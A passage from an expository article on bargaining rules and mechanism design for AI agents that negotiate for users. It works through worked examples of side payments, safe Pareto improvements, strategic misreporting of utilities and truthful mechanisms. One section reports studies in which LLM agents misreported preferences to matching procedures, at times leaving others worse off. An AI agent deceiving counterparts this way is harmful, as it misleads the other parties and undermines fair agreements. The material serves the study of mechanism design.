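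Endriss and colleagues prove that any deal, however complex, can be indispensable in this way unless it splits into separate deals among different agents. Five agents with 20 items have about 95 trillion possible allocations, so they can't check every deal. Selling one item at a time is enough if each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. That is plausible for unrelated second-hand goods, but not for a flight and a hotel room for the same trip.

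Under the second test, agents accept a deal if it raises the lowest utility among those taking part. Suppose Ana holds an item worth 3 to her and Ben holds one worth 7 to him. If they swap, Ana's utility is 12 and Ben's is 5. Ben loses 2, but the lowest utility rises from 3 to 5, so both agents agree. Trades that pass this test always end at a maximin outcome, measured by the agents' final utilities rather than their gains.

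Maximin is a much less natural rule for a user's agent to follow, because the agent has to accept losses for its own user and the agents have to compare utilities honestly. They also can't tell from a deal's participants alone whether it helps the worst-off agent in the whole group. Trading one item at a time may not be enough to reach the best maximin outcome, even if every agent either needs or doesn't need each item. Endriss and colleagues suggest maximin for groups with a common stake, such as the joint funders of a satellite, and the sum for strangers trading online.

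All these results assume that agents recognise a good deal when there is one. If utilities are private, an agent may understate its interest to get a better price, and a deal that would have helped everybody may never happen.

### What side payments change

The selfish test determines who gets which items, but not how much one person pays the other. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are in dollars, every efficient agreement is plan X plus some payment. These agreements all total $5, so the utilitarian sum ranks them equally. The Nash product and maximin both select the equal split, in which Ana pays Ben $1.50.

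| Rule | Gains without payments | Gains with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (4, 1) | any division of 5 |
| Nash product | (3, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Maximin | (2, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Payments make the rules agree, but they don't always benefit both users. Under the Nash product, payments raise the total from 4.5 to 5 but reduce Ana's share from 3 to 2.5. Without money, she gives up 2 for every 1 that Ben gains. With money, she gives up only 1, so maximizing the product gives Ben more. Ana might therefore prefer an agent that can't send money. Under maximin, both users gain from allowing payments.

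*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, has a more extreme case. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments between them, the Nash product gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million. One reader objected that this places no value on Bob's far better exchange rate. The author replied that the rates were a matter of luck and that Alice and Bob were equally necessary to the deal. If neither can get anything alone, that is a fair account of their bargaining positions. It doesn't follow that Alice deserves half, particularly if Bob worked for his advantage. The author accepts that Bob should first recover any costs of gaining it.

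The rules agree only if users have enough money. If Ana can pay Ben at most $1, the Nash product selects plan X with a $1 payment, which gives her 3 and Ben 2. Maximin selects a lottery between that agreement, with probability 2/3, and plan Y, also with $1 for Ben, so each expects 2⅓. Payments here only divide what the agents already know is available, though other procedures use them to reward truthful reports.

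### Users who can't agree on a rule

Suppose each agent must either insist on its user's favourite plan or yield. If only one insists, they adopt its user's plan. If both yield, they toss a fair coin between the plans, and if both insist, there is no deal. Agents that pursue different rules, like those in Stastny and colleagues' simulations, can both insist and end up with no deal.

The users could avoid the risk by agreeing on an outcome in advance, but each may expect to win. If Ana expects 4 and Ben expects 2, no agreement satisfies both, because even with payments they have only 5 to divide. A user may also pretend to be this confident as a bargaining tactic (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

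*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed that users change their agents' instructions together instead of agreeing on an outcome. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves both users at least as well off as they would have been under the old instructions, whatever the agents would have done under those instructions. For example, users can limit the options their agents consider, or give the agents different utilities to pursue.

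*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a version for threats, in which the agent cares as much about preventing a substitute harm as about preventing the harm somebody would normally threaten. A threatener can then get the same response by threatening the substitute, and if the substitute does less real damage, the user loses less when the threat is carried out. This doesn't require working out which side is in the stronger position, but the threatener has to believe that the agent has this goal.

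### A fallback for clashes

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers AI assistants that can read each other's code. In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, the users don't meet. The users can add an instruction to both programs to choose the third slot if the original programs would clash and both new programs contain this instruction.

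DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about users' beliefs, users are always willing to accept a fallback up to a limit. The limit is the least that each user gets from any efficient agreement, which is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. A draw with equal chances of X, Y and no deal could give them these amounts on average. The chance of no deal is needed to give Ben's agent a reason to compromise. Going straight to Y would be better for Ben and no worse for Ana, but Ben would then get 2 from a clash and only 1 from yielding to X, so his agent would have a strong reason to insist on Y.

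Even with the draw, a clash now gives each user exactly what they would get by yielding when the other side insists, so users lose nothing by being stubborn. The fallback is an improvement if the original programs stay the same. But if users respond by sending more stubborn agents, Ana and Ben could end up with 2 and 1 when they might otherwise have settled on X or Y, each of which is at least as good for both.

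### Better outcomes with the same incentives

Other versions avoid this problem by improving the outcomes without changing the agents' incentives. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) relies on two assumptions. Agents ignore any option that is worse for them than another, whatever the other side does. They also play two games the same way if the games differ only in how the players' utilities are scaled and shifted, which leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. In the paper's example, every payoff x becomes 2x + 4, which makes every outcome better for both players. It is then possible to tell that the new game is better without predicting how either player will behave.

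The new payoffs have to come from real actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute part of a sea route. Each would normally claim only the disputed part, because claiming the whole route is worse whatever the other country does. But if both claim the whole route, one with its navy and the other by announcement, their total payoff is higher than if they claim the disputed part in the same way. The countries can therefore play out the dispute on paper and commit to a lottery over real actions for each possible result. A country that would have won control still gets 5, joint control becomes worth 3.2 instead of 2, and losing control becomes worth 2 instead of 0. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce this, because people can check afterwards what each country did, which is much easier than checking what utilities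 an agent is pursuing.

Ana and Ben have no unused options like these, but they can use money. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let users commit to payments that depend on how the agents play on paper. For Ana and Ben, the best scheme of this kind always ends with plan X:

| What happens on paper | Old gains | New gains | What the users do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's agent insists | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | X, no payment |
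| Both agents yield | (3, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.5) | X, Ana pays Ben $0.50 |
| Only Ben's agent insists | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | X, Ana pays Ben $1 |
| Both agents insist | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | X, Ana gives away $2 and Ben gives away $1 |

Each of Ana's new gains is half the old one plus 2, and Ben's are unchanged, so both agents have the same incentives as before. The users must give away $3 after a clash to preserve these incentives. If they kept it, insisting would be less risky and the agents might play differently. The users can still profit by selling the right to the $3 in advance. An outsider who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a clash might pay 30 cents, which Ana and Ben can share, provided the buyer can't influence the agents.

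Without the outsider, Ana gets the whole improvement. X already has the largest possible total, so neither user can gain there unless the other loses, and Ben's 1 has to stay at 1. His other possible gains are 0 and 2. If a rescaling keeps the 1 fixed, raising the 2 pushes the 0 below zero, and raising the 0 lowers the 2.

These schemes never reduce the sum, the product or the smallest gain, so supporters of all three rules can accept them. They make some outcomes less harmful, but the users still haven't agreed on which outcome is right. If Ana's agent would have won plan X by being stubborn, it still does, and someone who thought that result unfair to Ben will still think so.

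They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine options per player. Combining paper games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because users can move the gains from one side to the other. Choosing an improvement is another bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point.

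## What a user gains by misreporting utilities

An agent that serves only its own user has a reason to lie whenever a false report leads to a better agreement for that user. Ana or Ben can gain this way under every rule compared so far, but which lie helps depends on the rule.

### A different lie for each rule

Suppose the platform asks for utilities in a common unit such as dollars, so a user can no longer rescale them without misreporting. Under the sum, the platform picks plan X if reports are honest, and Ben gets 1. If he multiplies his utilities by 3, X totals 7 and Y totals 8, so the platform picks Y and he gets 2. Any multiplier above 2 has this effect.

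Under maximin, honest reports lead to Y, and Ana is the one who gains by lying. If she divides her numbers by 4, the reported gains become (1, 1) for X and (0.5, 2) for Y. The platform then picks X, because its smallest reported gain is larger, and Ana's true utility rises from 2 to 4.

Scaling a user's utilities doesn't change which outcome maximizes the Nash product, but Ana can claim to have another offer worth 2 to her. If p is the probability of X, the product becomes 2p × (2 − p), which is largest at p = 1, so she gets X. If Ben instead claims a no-deal value of 1, the product is (2 + 2p)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so he gets Y.

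| Rule | Honest result | Lie | New result | Liar's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Ben multiplies his numbers by 3 | Y | 1 → 2 |
| Maximin | Y | Ana divides her numbers by 4 | X | 2 → 4 |
| Nash product | fair coin | Ana claims a no-deal value of 2 | X | 3 → 4 |
| Nash product | fair coin | Ben claims a no-deal value of 1 | Y | 1.5 → 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | fair coin | Ana claims a no-deal value of 2 | X with probability 2/3 | 3 → 3.33 |
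| Kalai-Smorodinsky | fair coin | Ben claims a no-deal value of 1 | X with probability 1/3 | 1.5 → 1.67 |

The same lies gain less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but a bigger lie gains more. If Ana claims a no-deal value of 3, she gets X with probability 0.875.

Even if a platform checked outside offers, Ana could get the same result by leaving her no-deal value at 0 and reporting that Y is also worth 0 to her. The product is then 4p × (2 − p), which is also largest at p = 1. She only has to make Y look no better than no deal, either by raising her reported no-deal value or by lowering her reported value for Y.

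If both users lie under the sum, each has a reason to exaggerate more than the other. Once Ana has also multiplied her numbers by 3, Ben needs a multiplier above 6 to outweigh her. Under maximin, each has a reason to report lower numbers than the other, so the reports shrink towards zero. Capping the reports stops the escalation under the sum but doesn't make them honest. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ana would report 10 for X and 0 for Y, Ben would report the reverse, and the two options would tie.

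Under the Nash product, Ana's claim of 2 and Ben's claim of 1 lead back to the fair coin, because 2p × (1 − p) is largest at p = ½. But neither has a reason to stop there. If Ben still claims 1, Ana could raise her claim to 3 and get X with probability 0.75. But if Ben has raised his claim to 1.75, she appears to need at least a 50 percent chance of X, while he appears to accept at most a 25 percent chance of X. They then can't agree, so both get nothing. False no-deal values therefore work like the simultaneous demands in Nash's game, and any lottery between the plans can be stable if each user claims exactly what that lottery would give them.

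### Lying about risk

By marking Y down, Ana also claims that she would gamble on X at worse odds than she really would. Economists have mostly studied this kind of lie as a lie about risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff.

Suppose two users divide one unit of money and get nothing if they disagree. The first reports a utility of x^a for a share x, and the second reports a utility of (1 − x)^b for the rest. A power of 1 means the user is risk-neutral, and a smaller power means more risk aversion. The Nash product, x^a × (1 − x)^b, is largest where a/x = b/(1 − x), so the first user gets a/(a + b). If the first user has square-root utility (a = ½) and the second has linear utility (b = 1), the first gets a third when both report honestly. If the first user claims linear utility too, they get half, and their true utility rises from 0.58 to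 0.71.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved a general version for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. As Rausser and Simon (2016) state it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, a user always does better when a more risk-averse opponent replaces the current one. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied the case where both users choose their reports. In the example, a/(a + b) increases with a for any b, so each user does best to claim as little risk aversion as the platform will believe. If neither user may claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be risk-neutral and split the money equally.

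The equal split comes from the limit on what users may claim. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) removes that limit. Suppose the first user honestly reports square-root utility, and the second claims that a share y is worth 1 − √(1 − y), which describes somebody who enjoys gambling. The Nash product then gives the second user three quarters. The first user's quarter has a true utility of 0.5, the same as a coin toss for the whole unit. Gómez's model uses that coin toss when the claims are too greedy to be compatible. If the second user's true utility is linear, stable agreements can give the first user anything from a quarter to a half. Whichever user can commit to a report first gets their preferred end of that range.

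Rausser and Simon also show that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile. Bargaining strength depends on how a user feels about gambles that might end in no deal, or in something almost as bad. A user can be more cautious than someone else about every other gamble and still get better terms against every opponent. Under the Nash product, a user who misreports therefore gains by seeming more willing to risk ending with no deal, but gains nothing by faking a taste for gambles among good outcomes.

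A user can sometimes gain by exaggerating their risk aversion. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that could leave a user worse off than no deal, such as a fixed-price building job on which the contractor might lose money. A more risk-averse contractor needs better terms to sign, and the Nash solution can provide them. In Osborne's model, where bargainers make moves without knowing each other's attitude to risk, a bargainer may also want to look more risk averse than they are.

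### When everyone lies

Suppose three users have to agree on a delivery date between day 0 and day 10. They want days 2, 4 and 9, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred day. The average of the preferred days gives the smallest total loss, so a platform that applies the utilitarian sum to honest reports picks day 5. The users who want days 2 and 4 would each do better by reporting an earlier day, and the user who wants day 9 would do better by reporting a later one. Once the reports reach 0, 2 and 10, no user can gain by changing theirs. The platform then picks day 4, so the middle user gets their preferred day by reporting day 2.

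*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such exaggeration is typical when the platform averages users' reports. If users all want different things, all but at most one exaggerate to the limit in equilibrium, where no user can gain by changing their report alone. When users don't know each other's targets, those with less weight exaggerate more. With ten equally weighted users, and targets equally likely to fall anywhere from day 0 to day 10, a user who wants day 5.2 reports day 7. Anyone whose target is at least half a day from the middle reports day 0 or day 10. A platform with many users would learn little more than which side of the middle each user's target is on.

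Lying can have a milder effect when users divide several goods. Suppose Ana and Ben must share 30 hours on a computing cluster and 30 hours of an engineer's time, and get nothing without a deal. From c cluster hours and e engineer hours, Ana's utility is c^(2/3) × e^(1/3). Ben's is the square root of c^(1/3) × e^(2/3), so he cares more about the engineer's time than Ana does and is more risk averse. If both report honestly, the Nash product gives Ana 24 cluster hours and 15 engineer hours, and Ben 6 and 15.

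Now suppose both claim that an hour of either kind is worth the same, and that their utility rises in proportion to their total hours. Maximising the Nash product then gives each of them 30 hours in total, in any mix. If they can choose the mix, Ana takes 20 cluster hours and 10 engineer hours, which leaves Ben with the 10 and 20 he would choose. Neither can gain by changing their report. The Nash product always gives a user at least half of the largest utility they say they could have, so as long as Ben makes this claim, he gets at least 30 hours and Ana gets at most 30. Her favourite way to spend 30 hours is 20 and 10, so she can't do better. The same argument applies to Ben.

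They have ended up with the allocation a market would have produced if they had started with equal budgets and an hour of either kind had the same price. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) proves that market allocations like this are equilibrium outcomes under a class of rules that includes the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) shows the same for relative utilitarianism and gives conditions under which no other outcomes are stable.

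The lies themselves can still differ. If two users divide one good under relative utilitarianism and one honestly reports linear utility, the other can get 90 percent of it by claiming that this much would satisfy them completely. If both claim that half would satisfy them completely, each gets half, and neither can gain by changing their claim.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) covers any number of users who trade goods they already own. Its result holds for every efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than with no deal. If all users report the same fixed exchange rates between goods, their reports imply no gains from trade for the rule to divide. A user can't profit by reporting something else, because everybody else must still get goods worth at least what they brought, at the rates they reported. The best that user can do is pick their favourite goods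 within the value of what they own, as they would in a market.

These theorems suggest that, at least when everyone lies skilfully, the choice of rule matters less than the earlier comparison implied, and much less than what users own at the start. If users reach the same market allocation under several rules, it makes no difference which of those rules the designer chooses.

The assumptions are demanding, however. The goods have to be finely divisible, nobody may claim to enjoy risk, and users have to settle on compatible reports. Kıbrıs's result covers only equilibria in which all reports are linear, and Gómez notes that Sobel found others. With more than two users, Kıbrıs also assumes that everyone prefers having some of every good to having none of one. Without this assumption, the result can fail even for two users when they share the cost of something both will use, and one of Kıbrıs's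 examples ends in an agreement that is inefficient by their true utilities. Plans X and Y are not divisible goods, and lying about them led to a tie under the capped sum and to almost any outcome, including no deal, under the product.

### One liar among honest users

The choice of rule matters more when some users lie and others don't. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measure how much a user can gain by lying. In their model, users divide a budget among projects, and each user wants as much of it as possible to go to the projects they approve. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a user could multiply their utility by lying.

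Under the sum, which spends everything on the most widely approved projects, the ratio is 1, so a user gains nothing by lying. This depends on users answering only yes or no, so they have no numbers to inflate. Under the Nash product the ratio is 2, and under leximin it grows in proportion to the number of projects.

Under leximin, a user can gain by hiding her approval of a project. In a small example, two users approve only project A, three approve A and B, one approves B and C, and one approves only C. Leximin spends half the budget on A and half on C, so the user who approves B and C gets a utility of ½. If she claims to approve only B, spending on C no longer counts toward her reported utility, and leximin spends a third of the budget on each project. Her true utility rises to ⅔ because she likes both B and C.

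The limit for the Nash product also holds when users report full utility functions with constant or diminishing returns. To prove it, Aziz and colleagues divide each user's true utility after the lie by their utility under honest reports. Because the honest allocation has the largest product, these ratios add up to at most n for n users. If the liar's ratio were above 2, the ratios of the other n − 1 users would have to add up to less than n − 2. But one user's report can't reduce the product of the other users' utilities by a factor of more than e, about 2.72, which keeps the total of their ratios above n − 2. The liar's ratio therefore can't exceed 2.

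In simulations, users could gain by lying in almost every case under both the Nash product and leximin, but the gains under the product were never large.

This protection disappears if users can lie about their no-deal values. When ten users with linear utilities divide one unit of money and truthfully report no-deal values of zero, the Nash product gives each 0.1. If one falsely claims a no-deal value of 0.9, that user gets 0.9 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.1, for a total of 0.91.

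Calculating the no-deal value from other reports may not stop users from gaining by misreporting. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, study users who either like an item or don't. Five users each receive one of five items by lottery, and the no-deal value is a user's chance of getting something they like if the items are handed out at random. Two users like only the first item, so the Nash rule gives each a 50 percent chance of it. One of them then claims to like the second item too, which two other users want. This doubles her no-deal value from 1/5 to 2/5, so the rule gives her a higher chance of getting an item she claims to like, to keep her gain in line with the other users' gains. The second item is now in greater demand, so it supplies only part of the increase. The rest comes from the first item, and her chance of getting it rises from 50 to 55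 percent.

### What a liar has to know

Stuart Armstrong makes a general argument about misreporting in *Lying in negotiations*. Suppose Ana is honest and Ben knows her utilities. Ben can get any agreement that the rule would pick for Ana and some possible partner by reporting that partner's utilities as his own. The choice of rule therefore determines only which agreements a liar can choose from. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, according to Armstrong, these are all the outcomes that both users prefer to no deal.

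If a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben picks the plan, neither has a reason to lie, because each does best by naming their true favourite. In the two-plan example, this produces the same result as the Nash product, an equal chance of X and Y. But the procedure can miss a compromise that both users prefer. If a third plan were worth 3.5 to Ana and 1.8 to Ben, both would prefer it to the coin toss, but neither would pick it because it is not their favourite.

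The argument is correct but depends on Ben knowing a lot. Without Ana's numbers, he can't work out which false report would get him Y, and exaggerating too much could end the negotiation. Rules differ in how much of this knowledge a liar needs.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, compare two rules for sharing out goods such as family heirlooms. One of them, the egalitarian rule, rescales each user's total to 1 and then applies leximin. Under this rule, the way for users to gain is always to understate the value of what they receive and overstate the value of what they don't. In one example, the first of three users values four goods at 3, 1, 1 and 0. She gets about 93 percent of her favourite if she reports honestly, but all of it if she reports its value as 2.5, because she then looks harder to satisfy. A user can try this while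 knowing hardly anything about the others.

The other rule is the market with equal budgets, which for goods gives the same result as the Nash product when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Under this rule, a small lie about something a user doesn't receive has no effect. Whether a user should overstate or understate the value of something they do receive depends on everybody's reports, and a user who guesses the direction wrongly loses by lying. In one example with three users, the best false report is the square root of the true value, which is higher than the true value if that value is below 1 and lower if it is above 1.

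AI agents may be good at finding these lies in simple settings but poor at it in complicated ones. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models that could see everyone's preferences reported rankings to procedures that assigned them partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank an option first, agents often misreported and got a partner they liked at least as well, sometimes leaving others worse off. Under a more complex procedure, many of their lies left the agents themselves worse off.

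Knowing the other side's position didn't help the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* either. Agents that knew the other side's limit made milder opening demands and conceded more than agents that had to guess it. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agents opened with a demand beyond what the other side could accept, and this worked in their favour. These agents therefore fell far short of the worst case, Armstrong's well-informed liar. A designer shouldn't count on that lasting, since a user could run a separate program to search for the best false report.

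### Lying to one's own agent

Developers can train agents not to lie, but an honest agent will still pass on false numbers if it believes them. A user who invents a rival offer and tells only the agent about it benefits from both the lie and the agent's sincerity in repeating it.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this with simpler software. Each user enters their private values into a learning agent, which plays the same game many times against the other users' agents. It adjusts its choices so that, in hindsight, no single fixed choice would have done much better. A user can gain by entering false values, even though the agent faithfully pursues the values it is given, because the other agents learn from its choices and change their behaviour in response.

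In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms report this cost honestly to their agents, each agent learns to produce 1/6, for a profit of 1/36 per round. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, that agent produces more and the other learns to produce less. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32, while the honest firm's falls to 1/64. When both firms choose their best lies, each claims a cost of 2/5, and both produce so much that each earns only 1/50, less than if neither had lied, although their customers get a lower price.

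How much harm misreporting does depends on the game. In games like matching pennies, where one side wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, a user can gain by lying if the other user is honest. In one example, this raises the user's average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3. If both users lie as well as they can, both get the same payoffs as if they had both been honest. In another example, one user has an option that is best whatever the other side does. By overstating the value of their other option, that user gets their agent to play it, and the other agent responds in a way that benefits both users, raising the first user's payoff from 2 to nearly 3.

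Kolumbus and Nisan's agents are much simpler than a language model that negotiates once over a lease, so their numbers don't apply to that case. But the incentive to misreport exists wherever the other side responds to how an agent behaves. It can exist even under a procedure that rewards honesty when people act for themselves. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person who bids directly can't do better than bid what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users who bid through learning agents can gain by giving those agents false values.

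## Mechanisms that make truthful reports pay

In mechanism design, a designer first decides which agreement users ought to reach, given their true utilities, then looks for payments, penalties or restrictions that will lead self-interested users to it. The designer usually aims for a truthful mechanism, in which no user can do better by reporting false utilities.

Under some mechanisms, honesty is a user's best choice whatever other users report. A weaker guarantee, which economists call Bayesian, makes honesty best on average for a user who expects the others to be honest and knows how likely each of their possible preferences is. The stronger guarantee suits agents that have never met, because they don't need any information about each other to rely on it.

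### The revelation principle

The revelation principle implies that no haggling procedure can beat a well-designed way of asking users for reports. If users can reach an outcome in equilibrium under any procedure, a platform can also reach it by asking for their utilities in a way that gives them no reason to lie.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the proof in a few lines. The platform asks each user in confidence for their utilities, works out what a user with those utilities would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If Ana could gain by lying to the platform, she could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if her utilities were different, so she wasn't in equilibrium there.

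The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. The principle is especially useful for impossibility proofs, because if no truthful mechanism reaches an outcome, no equilibrium of any bargaining protocol does either, however many rounds the protocol has.

### Paying for the sum

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism picks the agreement with the largest total utility and charges each user whatever their participation costs the others. It requires utilities measured in money. If the numbers in the two-plan example are dollars, the platform picks X, which totals $5. Without Ana it would have picked Y, which is worth $1 more to Ben, so she pays $1 and has a net gain of $3. Without Ben it would still have picked X, so he pays nothing.

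| Reports | Plan | Ana pays | Ben pays | Ana's true gain | Ben's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | X | $1 | $0 | $3 | $1 |
| Ben multiplies his numbers by 3 | Y | $0 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Ana divides her numbers by 4 | Y | $0 | $0.50 | $2 | $1.50 |

Ben's exaggeration still gets him plan Y, but he now pays more than the extra value he gets from Y over X. The mechanism works because Ana's gain after payment equals her own value for the chosen plan, plus Ben's reported value for it, minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore wants the platform to maximise the sum of those two values, which it will do if she reports her own truthfully.

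Ana's dollar has to leave the group. If the platform gave it to Ben, he would have a reason to exaggerate how much he prefers Y. He could claim that Y is worth $1.99 more to him than X, and the platform would still pick X but would give him $1.99. After the payment, Ana and Ben have $4 between them, which is no more than Y would have given them without a payment. If the platform keeps the money, it also profits when its users disagree.

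The mechanism is also vulnerable to a user with several agents. Suppose Ana sends two agents that pose as separate users, and each claims that X is worth $10 more to it than Y. Either claim alone outweighs Ben's, so removing one agent wouldn't change the plan, and neither pays anything. Ana would get X free even if choosing it over Y cost Ben $9.

Payments can give users a reason to report truthfully under the utilitarian sum, but not under maximin or the Nash product if those rules are applied to the plans' values before payments. For truthful reporting to be in users' interest, a user who would pay more to move from plan Y to plan X must get at least as high a chance of X as one who would pay less. Maximin can violate this condition. Suppose it picks Y when X is worth $4 to Ana and Y is worth $2, but picks X when they are worth $1 and 50 cents. Ana would pay up to $2 for the move in the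 first case and only 50 cents in the second. It would take an extra charge of at least $2 for X to stop her from reporting the lower values in the first case, but any extra charge above 50 cents would make her give up X in the second.

The Nash product fails in the same way. Ana gets a two-thirds chance of X if she values the two options at $5 and $2, but only a quarter if she values them at $10 and $6, even though she would then pay $4 instead of $3 to move to X. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if users may attach any dollar values to three or more options, payments can make a rule truthful only if it maximises a weighted sum of those values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some options.

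An agent may not recognise when honesty benefits it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether language-model agents reported truthfully depended on the model.

### Keeping the money in the group

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way to keep the payments among the users. Their expected-externality mechanism charges each user for the loss their report causes the others, averaged over everything the others might report. Ben's report doesn't affect what Ana pays, so receiving her payment gives him no reason to misreport.

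Suppose Ben doesn't know whether X is worth $4 or $6 to Ana, and Ana doesn't know whether Y is worth $2 or $4 to Ben. Each thinks the two values are equally likely, and the other numbers stay the same. If Ana reports $4, the platform picks X only when Ben reports $2. This costs him $1 half the time, so she pays him 50 cents. If she reports $6, the platform always picks X, which costs Ben either $1 or $3, so she pays him the average, $2. By the same reasoning, Ben pays Ana nothing if he reports $2 and $1 if he reports $4.

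With the original values, the platform picks X. Ana ends up with $3.50 and Ben with $1.50, so they keep the full $5 between them. Ana has no reason to claim $6, because that would raise her payment by $1.50, while winning X in the other half of cases is worth only $1 to her on average.

Honesty now benefits users only in the weak sense, and the platform needs accurate probabilities. Myerson and Satterthwaite also point out that a user who knows their own preferences may expect to do worse under the mechanism than with no deal, and would then refuse to take part.

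### Trades that private values prevent

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this flaw cannot be eliminated in general. In their setting, a seller has one object, and the seller and a buyer each know only their own value for it. Their ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible. No procedure can then meet three conditions at once: trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outside money is needed.

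According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, honesty requires leaving each side a profit that depends on its private value, and the gains from trade can't cover both profits. Suppose a laptop is worth $30 to its owner and $60 to a buyer. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism would charge the buyer $30 and pay the seller $60, leaving the platform short by $30, the whole gain from the trade.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The best procedure without a subsidy trades only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. The two sides can reach this result by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of their value, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of theirs. If the seller's value is $30 and the buyer's is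 $60, they trade at $46.67. If the buyer's value is $50 instead, the seller asks for $45 and the buyer offers $41.67, so they lose a trade worth $20.

Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, study a simpler procedure in which the platform announces a price and the trade happens if both sides accept it. Each side then does best by answering honestly, whatever the other side does. If both sides' values come from the same distribution, setting the price at that distribution's mean achieves at least half of the possible gains from trade.

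| Procedure for the laptop | When it changes hands | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy averaging $16.67 | whenever the buyer values it more | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | buyer's value is at least $25 higher | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | seller's value is below $50, buyer's above | 75% |
| Broker maximising its own profit | buyer's value is at least $50 higher | 50%, including the broker's profit |

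The 84 percent, exactly 27/32, depends on both sides having the right beliefs and acting on them. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, doubts that people do this in an unfamiliar game. Traders who assume the other side names prices at random bargain too hard, and midpoint pricing works worse for them than a platform that asks traders for their values and makes honesty the best strategy. Traders who reason one step further bargain too gently, and midpoint pricing works better for them than any mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy. The revelation principle can therefore fail when people aren't in equilibrium. For agents from different developers, the fixed price seems a sensible choice, since it gives up only about nine percentage points and doesn't require them to reason about how the other side will bargain.

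The theorem has exceptions when only a few values are possible. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

### Applying a rule to what remains

If incentives make some outcomes unattainable, a platform can apply its rule to the rest. Myerson (1979), in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, did this for the Nash product. He limited the feasible set to the expected utilities that users can get from mechanisms that are truthful in the weak sense, then applied a generalised Nash product that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed for bargainers with private information.

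If the platform averages each laptop trader's gain over all the values they might have, the sum, the product and maximin all select the best unsubsidised procedure. That procedure has the largest total gain, about $14.06, and gives each trader half of it.

The rules can again give different results once users know their own values. Under that procedure, a seller who values the laptop at $80 can never sell it, because no buyer would value it at $105. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends the Nash solution to such cases. The solution is a truthful mechanism that is both equitable and efficient, as in Shapley's test, but in "virtual" utilities. These exaggerate the difference between a user's utility and that of anyone tempted to pose as that user.

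### Without money

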